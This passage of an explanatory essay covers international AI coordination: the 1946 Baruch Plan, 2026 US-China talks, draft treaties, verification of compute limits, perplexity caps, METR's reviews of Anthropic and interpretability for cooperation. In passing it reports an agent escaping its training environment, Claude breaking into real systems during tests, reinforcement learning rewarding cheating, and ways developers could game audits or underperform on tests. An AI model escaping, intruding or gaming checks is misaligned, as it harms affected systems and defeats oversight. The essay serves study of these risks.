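Applying an old rule to a new problem takes time, though. In the case that established the duty to prevent cross-border harm, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged American farms in the 1920s, and the tribunal gave its final ruling in 1941. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither China nor the United States accepts it in general. The harm must also be foreseeable, and experts disagree about whether advanced AI will be harmful. Governments can argue that old rules already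 apply in order to avoid new ones, as Russia did when it contended that the existing laws of war already governed autonomous weapons.

### The failed plan of 1946

After Hiroshima, governments seriously considered handing control of atomic energy, then a new technology, to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this attempt in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

In March 1946 an American committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down. Plan A revives this idea by placing data centres in third countries.

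President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, partly because Congress liked him. Baruch changed the proposal so that private companies would keep much of the mining, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all countries banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto.

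The talks had collapsed by the end of the year. In the final vote, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

The order of the steps was an obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed agreement is worth 3 to each side, but the side that reveals its sites first loses 2 if the other then walks away. It should go first only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will finish. If the two sides could split their concessions into ten matching exchanges, the side going first would risk only 0.2 at the start, and a chance of about 6% would be enough. But some concessions, such as revealing the location of a secret plant, can't be split this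 way.

Another obstacle was that inspections reveal sensitive information about the party being inspected. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his country's survival, since a list of atomic plants could also be used to choose targets. Large AI data centres are easier to see, even from satellites, but an inspector might steal AI's sensitive secrets, which are the models and the methods for training them.

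The American side was also overconfident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. Anyone who expects a permanent lead in AI will find a treaty equally unattractive.

Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the Security Council veto, which critics at the time considered pointless. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would be free to respond, including by war, whatever the Council's rules were. An AI agreement between China and the United States would similarly depend on what each country could do alone if the other cheated.

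Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it failed for several independent reasons, including Stalin's determination to have a bomb and quarrels over Europe. They warn that one case cannot show how often such attempts fail. The case also differs from AI. States controlled the early atomic programmes, the danger was easy to understand, and nuclear tests were easier to detect than AI training. Expanding a nuclear arsenal adds little once it can survive an attack and strike back, whereas the value of better AI has no obvious limit.

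Zaidi and Dafoe think that rough equality between the superpowers would have made a balanced deal on nuclear weapons easier to find. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, so neither country would have to give up a monopoly. That is a reason to negotiate before automated research can widen the gap, although the gap in compute is already large.

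### What China and the United States agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Some of the results are known from official accounts of the talks and others from remarks to the press.

The September meeting between Trump and Xi produced the firmest agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a line of communication about AI safety. The White House also announced that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called the talks that had just taken place the countries'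 first AI dialogue, though officials from both had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time of the talks Roytburg reported.

In November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remark binds neither government. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the arrangement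 would work.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier understanding was narrower and also not a treaty, but both governments included it in their published accounts.

None of these understandings limits development. The safety channel may still be the most useful of them, because it could keep a state from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese networks, a quick and credible warning might prevent retaliation. That would help in a game of chicken, but in a prisoner's dilemma both states would keep racing even if they were talking to each other.

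### The case for a new treaty

If existing law cannot restrain a race, governments could write a treaty that does. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. It proposes a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

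China and the United States would lead the proposed agreement through a joint council. MIRI estimates that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A deal between only the two countries would probably last no more than a couple of years before the next closest country caught up, so the agreement has to cover everyone. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

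Under these limits, a hidden project with 16 H100s would at first be too slow to matter. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the project would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could build an equally capable model in about 18 days. This is why the draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, a ban that is probably its most controversial feature.

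Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. That argument is getting weaker as AI systems do more of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, because counting and interviewing people will reveal less.

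The draft treaty restricts training but leaves people free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this would no longer be enough once someone had trained a system that could substantially automate AI research, because governments would then also have to control the use of that system, by more invasive means. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now might need those tougher controls from the start.

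Some critics think a long halt is unnecessary because AI could soon do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it, so they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early. Other critics fear that tracking researchers and chips would give governments the tools of a police state. The draft's supporters answer that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Both dangers are real, but the second matters more only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners.

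In the book that Chesterman reviews, Maas argues that bans on AI techniques tend to work badly because the same technique has harmless uses, so Maas would focus on what systems can do. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a compute limit also stops harmless models and misses dangerous ones that need little compute. The draft makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it would stop fewer harmless models, but it would still miss the dangerous ones.

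The UN Charter would also limit enforcement. The draft begins with sanctions but allows its members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project if sanctions fail. States that join could consent to this, but a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out, and China and the United States could not authorise each other to bomb that state's data centres. They would need either Security Council authorisation, which Britain, France or Russia could veto, or a claim of self-defence as weak as state B's.

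Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as support grows. Chesterman doubts that major institutions arise without a crisis, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, but he acknowledges that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. Zaidi and Dafoe found that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical plans respectable. The American government took up such a plan in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, but had given up hope of agreement by the middle of that year.

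## How could rivals check that a limit is being kept?

A government is unlikely to hold back its own companies for long unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. It also has secrets to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes ideal verification as a scheme that shows one country that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states might verify them. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics so that its conclusions hold even in bad conditions.

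How hard verification is depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit on | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, large buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Smuggled chips, small sites, chips rented abroad |
| Training runs | Very little | How many chips worked on one model, and for how long |
| Capability | What released models can do | Unreleased models, and skills that nobody has tested |
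| Internal use | Almost nothing | Which models do the company's own work |
| Pace of research | Releases and publications, often months later | Experiments, new methods, and how much AI speeds them up |

A limit on compute is the easiest to check because chips take up space and use a lot of electricity. A limit on training runs is harder to check, since the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment. If OpenAI used the chips for other work, its data centres would have looked the same from outside, and rivals would have had to take its word for the pause.

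Internal use of a model leaves even fewer traces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had no obvious way to learn that Anthropic's best model was unreleased.

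### Following the chips

Keeping records of who owns each advanced AI chip would need no new technology. Only a few companies can make these chips, and each could report the serial number and buyer of every chip it ships. Owners could then report resales. But the records would miss chips that changed hands before record-keeping began, as well as any smuggled later. The US government also couldn't rely on records of Huawei's chips unless China let outsiders check the factories.

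A location check tests whether a chip is at its recorded location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

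Timing a chip's reply is easier than stopping an owner with a good laboratory from extracting the chip's key and answering from somewhere else. Bucknall and colleagues judged in 2025 that secure hardware for verifying how chips are used was at an early stage, and suggested spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

Rivals can already use satellite images and estimates of power use without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye used both to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, but their 90% confidence interval ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

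A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. This assumes each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, and so contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips might draw 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes.

A new 40-megawatt building in the countryside would be hard to hide, but the same chips inside a larger site would not stand out. The range of estimates for Horinger's chip count is 105,000 chips wide, enough for three forbidden runs at once. Colossus 2, which has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity, could finish one in two and a half days. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a country has enough chips for a forbidden run, but not whether it has carried one out.

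Inspectors inside the data centre could learn much more. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the nuclear agency's tools could apply to AI. Counting chips resembles accounting for uranium, and inspectors could put seals and cameras on both. But enriching uranium to weapons grade leaves particles that inspectors can find later, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip.

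Inspectors would need records of what a developer's chips did. The developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training and lodge a digital fingerprint of each one, so that it couldn't alter the copies undetected. An inspector would repeat randomly chosen segments of the training run and check the results against the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, repeating 60 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

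Checking a developer's records of its runs only works for chips the inspector knows about. A developer could hand over perfect records of a permitted run and carry out a forbidden one somewhere else, so inspectors also need a reliable count of chips. Researchers have tried such methods on small models, but no country has accepted them for its most advanced ones. Inspectors might also learn about a site's hardware and security, which gives a rival good reason to refuse inspections.

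### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Even a perfectly enforced compute limit becomes weaker over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that now requires the 10²⁶ run would require about a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two.

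| Years after the limit starts | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 MW |

After four years, a project of this kind would use only as much power as about 400 homes, so satellite images would be of little help in detecting it. A developer that obeyed the limit would benefit too, because by then a legal run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

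Governments could lower the limit by two-thirds every year to compensate. But the limit would then cover more and more companies and universities, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Better chips would make the sites even harder to find, because fewer chips could do the same work.

Improvement may also speed up as AI takes over more research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks efficiency gains drive a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The researcher therefore preferred OpenAI's proposed measure of capability to counting compute alone.

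### Can developers agree on a measure of capability?

A limit on capability would not weaken in this way, but developers would have to agree on how to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Altman and Brockman based their own proposal on the idea eight days later.

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the formula for a text of *t* tokens:

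perplexity = exp[−(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ*)]

Here *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. Σ adds up the logarithms for all tokens. Researchers call the expression in square brackets the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a text of four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39)/4, or 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave every correct token a probability of ½, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

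Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a safety milestone, such as better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki put the loss on OpenAI's own test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to bring new abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for.

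In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that careful developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. But Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Without checks, the rule would give a rival in a stag hunt little assurance that other developers were keeping to it.

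Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. Kaplan also argued that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

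To illustrate the first objection, Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but on a capability index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Most of the difference must therefore come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

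Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among open-weight models that reason before they answer, scores on Epoch AI's index rose over time even when the underlying model's perplexity stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers would move resources to the stages of training that the cap doesn't cover.

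That shift could itself be dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating if cheating earns a high score, and Kaplan warned that more reinforcement learning might be more dangerous than better pretraining. The objection is strong against a cap on perplexity alone. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning can make a model much better without lowering its loss, and his proposal would combine perplexity with other measures, so the objection is weaker against it.

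Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the example text into two tokens instead of four but gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity is then 8 instead of 2.83, although it predicts the text equally well. Developers can correct for this by calculating loss per character, if they all use the same text.

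Rivals don't currently check whether a limit is being kept. OpenAI and Anthropic each test prediction on their own internal code, so Kaplan considers their scores incomparable. A public test text could end up in the training data and make a model look better at prediction than it is, but rivals couldn't check a score on a private text. An outside organisation could keep a secret text and test every model on it, but developers would have to let it test models that are still in training.

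A developer under a cap would also have a reason to make its model look worse. It could, for example, leave material that resembles the test out of pretraining and teach it later, and an outsider could detect this only by examining the whole training process. Perplexity therefore seems more useful to rivals as a measure of how fast pretraining is improving than as a limit by itself. Mowshowitz likewise considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, and cares most at first about how the score changes between a company's successive models.

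A mathematical proof that a system meets a safety specification would be far stronger evidence than any score. But Bucknall and colleagues consider today's proof methods inadequate for language models and for AI agents that interact with people.

### What can an outside reviewer confirm?

Checking pretraining scores, internal use and the pace of research requires someone to look inside the company. METR has done this several times at Anthropic, with different levels of access.

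Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

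The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its arguments and compare it with the public version, but they could not confirm the evidence behind it. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

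In November, METR published two assessments for which it had much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. So even a well-informed outsider could not say for certain whether Anthropic had reached a limit it had set for itself.

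The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it would not have settled the question.

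These redactions reflect a general problem with limiting the pace of research. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals move faster. A reviewer that both sides trust could see the evidence and report only the conclusion. METR might be able to do this for rival American companies, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, and would want to help choose the inspectors.

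The reviews so far have also depended on the company's cooperation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) involved additional private evidence, which METR requested and received in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game the review. A company that was secretly racing after agreeing to slow down would try to do this.

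Outside access can still reveal problems that nobody is hiding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed some transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

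Errors can also go unnoticed outside a company for a long time. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models. The public learned of this from Anthropic. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might have found the error sooner, though Anthropic's own employees had that access for all eleven months.

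Whistleblowers can reveal what a company tries to hide from evaluators. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it falls to 18%, so whistleblowing will become less reliable as AI agents take over the work and fewer people know what is happening.

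California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, but few countries have similar rules for AI. Someone in a secret military programme who did the same would face prison or worse. Whistleblowers are therefore a better check on companies in open societies than on states, so a suspicious rival will see relying on them as one-sided.

### Safety research that rivals could share

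A state will not trust a monitoring device that its rival designed alone. The two could develop verification methods together, but working with a rival has its own dangers. Bucknall and colleagues consider four:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots more useful as well as safer.
- The rival may gain more from the work than its partner does.
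- Joint work may expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- A partner may use its access to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four areas of research against these dangers.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a rival's hardware |
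| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | An international computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model |

Rivals can work on verification with little risk of improving each other's models, because verification mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, does not make the resulting model any better. The work can still reveal sensitive details of a chip's design, but some proposed monitoring devices might reduce this risk because they would not depend on the type of chip.

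Protocols work well because they write down what all sides already know. Two governments can define an AI incident, or agree on how a company should report one, without showing each other a model. They can also set standards for protecting models against theft while keeping their own security measures secret. Chinese companies have already signed voluntary safety commitments, which negotiators can compare with Western ones.

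Evaluations are riskier because testers try to find the most a model can do, and their methods may improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" produced much better answers, and developers later built the idea into their products. Rivals could start with tests for false or biased answers, which carry less risk than tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure to be harder, but they do not advise against it.

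They ranked the kinds of cooperation by judgement rather than measurement, and did not compare how much good each would do. Protocols might rank highly partly because they require so little of anyone. Verification research looks more valuable for stopping a race, since it could give each side a reason to believe the other.

A state that helps to design a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a weakness. This would work better for software than for chips, because inspecting a chip for hidden changes takes expensive equipment and may destroy the chip.

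Rivals have cooperated on security technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly over their territory with agreed sensors of limited resolution, and could inspect the aircraft first.

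The closest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to verify it. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

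## Could interpretability make cooperation easier?

Inspectors who count chips and repeat parts of a training run can learn how a developer built a model, but not whether the model is misaligned. Interpretability research might help them find out, because it examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. If rivals could check each other's systems this way, each would have less reason to fear what the other was about to release.

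Andrew Critch, who later imagined the runaway "production web", made this argument in 2020 while comparing areas of AI research. Critch expected companies and governments that relied heavily on AI to become opaque to one another, making cooperation harder. Critch thought better interpretability could help rival institutions and countries agree on treaties, and that this might be its most important use. For value in preventing an existential catastrophe, Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 and research on teaching AI systems human preferences 1, partly because companies already had good commercial reasons to do the latter.

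Others were less enthusiastic. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected 19 reasons to do interpretability research, and a small discussion group rated each out of ten. "Enabling coordination/cooperation" came last, just below helping regulators. The group preferred speeding up alignment research, auditing models for deception, and auditing them for misalignment in general.

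Nanda called these ratings off-the-cuff, and they are weaker evidence against Critch's idea than they seem. Finding real examples of previously theoretical dangers came fourth, and Nanda's description of it included using the examples to coordinate a slowdown. The group may have doubted only that rivals would ever inspect each other's models, not that interpretability could help them agree.

### Four ways to use it

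Interpretability could help rivals cooperate in at least four ways, which need different tools and different access.

| Use | What the tools must do | Who needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a rival's system | Rule out dangerous aims in a particular model | The rival, or an inspector both sides trust, needs the model's weights |
| Showing everyone a danger | Find one clear example of it | The developer that finds it, and others who want to repeat the test |
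| Reassuring rivals | Catch problems that a careful developer would otherwise miss | Outsiders need to see how the developer audits and what it does when a model fails |
| Checking a training limit | Reveal what a developer trained into a model or left in it | Inspectors need the weights, ideally from several stages of training |

Trusting a rival's system is the hardest, because the trust is misplaced if the inspector overlooks even one dangerous aim. The inspector needs the weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. It must also confirm that the model it inspects is the one the rival will use.

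Showing everyone a danger is easier, because one convincing example is enough. Suppose a company finds that a model which behaves well in tests is secretly planning to deceive its users. If other companies can run the same check on their own models, they don't have to take the first company's word for it, and nobody has to give a rival any weights. Shared evidence might persuade an optimistic developer whose haste would otherwise prevent pacing. But if good tools kept finding nothing wrong, optimists would have a better argument for going fast.

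A developer can also use interpretability to reassure its rivals. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that people who know a developer audits its models deeply will worry less that it will release something risky, and so be less likely to race it. Rivals don't need access to the weights to be reassured, but they do need to know that the developer will act on a failed audit. A careless developer can publish audits too, as long as its models keep passing, but it would be much less willing to withhold a valuable model that failed. A record of models withheld after failing is therefore better evidence of care than a record of passes.

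There is already a small example of how interpretability could help check limits on training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after further training to find what it had changed. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So if rivals agreed to remove such knowledge, a model might still have it and pass a test of what it knew, but an inspector with access to the weights would be more likely to notice. A limit on the pace of research would be much harder to check this way, since a finished model's internals are unlikely to show how quickly its developer is working on the next one.

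### When programs can read each other

Game theorists have studied an ideal version of this kind of openness. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz replaced the players of a game with programs that read each other's code before they act. These programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose A submits a program that is careful if the other program's text is identical to its own, and goes fast otherwise. If B submits the same program, both are careful and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program goes fast and B gets at most 1. When both submit this program, neither can gain by changing its own alone, so both being careful is now an equilibrium.

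Unlike an ordinary promise, the program binds A, because its instructions determine what it does. Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium, since A can get at most 1 against a program that always goes fast. But A loses nothing by submitting the conditional program, which also gets 1 in that case. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a developer that was careful alone got 0.

Requiring identical text is brittle, because a single extra space would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a more tolerant design. With a small probability, say 10%, the program chooses to be careful without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one chooses to be careful without simulating,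 and that choice is copied back up the chain until both programs are careful. A program that always goes fast meets a careful opponent only 10% of the time, so it averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, compared with the 3 it would get by being careful.

Cooperation can also survive some misreading. Suppose A and B both submit conditional programs, but each program mistakes the other for a racer 10% of the time. Each developer then averages 2.8. If A switches to a program that always goes fast and B's program detects this 80% of the time, A averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is worse than cooperating. If B's program detects it only 30% of the time, A averages 3.1 and does better by cheating. With these numbers, B's program must detect cheating more than 40% of the time to make it worse for A than cooperating.

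Real developers are far from this ideal. Interpretability tools can't show whether a company will hurry, because people make that decision. A company could also retrain its model the day after inspectors examine it. And a language model has no source code that sets out its plans. It consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which may produce caution in one situation and recklessness in another. Two safe models from different companies would have very different weights, so an inspector couldn't simply compare them.

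The theory might fit better if AI systems bargained for their owners, as X and Y did in the earlier example, because inspectors would then be examining the system that made the decisions. But X and Y fought half the time because X did not know whether Y was strong, and Tennenholtz's programs do not reveal their owners' secrets.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton addressed this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). Their programs can reveal private information on condition that the other side has committed to using it in an agreed way. They found cases where full cooperation is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

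The bargaining example shows why the condition matters. A strong Y expected 60 from a fight and a weak Y expected 20, and X did best by offering 20. Suppose a strong Y could prove its strength, but the proof would expose a weakness that cut the value of fighting from 60 to 50. X could then offer just over 50, which is less than the 60 a strong Y expects if it fights without revealing the weakness, so a strong Y would rather stay silent and fight.

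If Y can read X's program first, Y can reveal its strength only if the program is bound to offer 65 to a strong Y and 25 to a weak one. Either kind of Y then gets 5 more than before, X averages 55 instead of 50, and they never fight.

Two companies could do something similar without submitting any programs. Each could give its audit results to an intermediary, which would pass them on only after receiving both sets, and only for purposes the companies had agreed on. Both would have to trust the intermediary, as they would any outside reviewer.

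### How much is a passed audit worth?

Suppose company A believes there is a 20% chance that company B's model is misaligned, and an inspector audits the model. The audit mistakenly fails 10% of sound models. If B's model passes, A's confidence that it is sound should depend on the share of misaligned models the audit catches. The table covers 1,000 models like B's, of which 200 are misaligned and 800 are sound.

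| | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that pass | 40 | 140 |
| Sound models that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of misalignment after a pass | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Chance of misalignment after a fail | 67% | 43% |

A pass on the better audit cuts A's estimate by almost three-quarters, but a pass on the weaker one barely changes it because 140 of the 200 misaligned models would have passed too.

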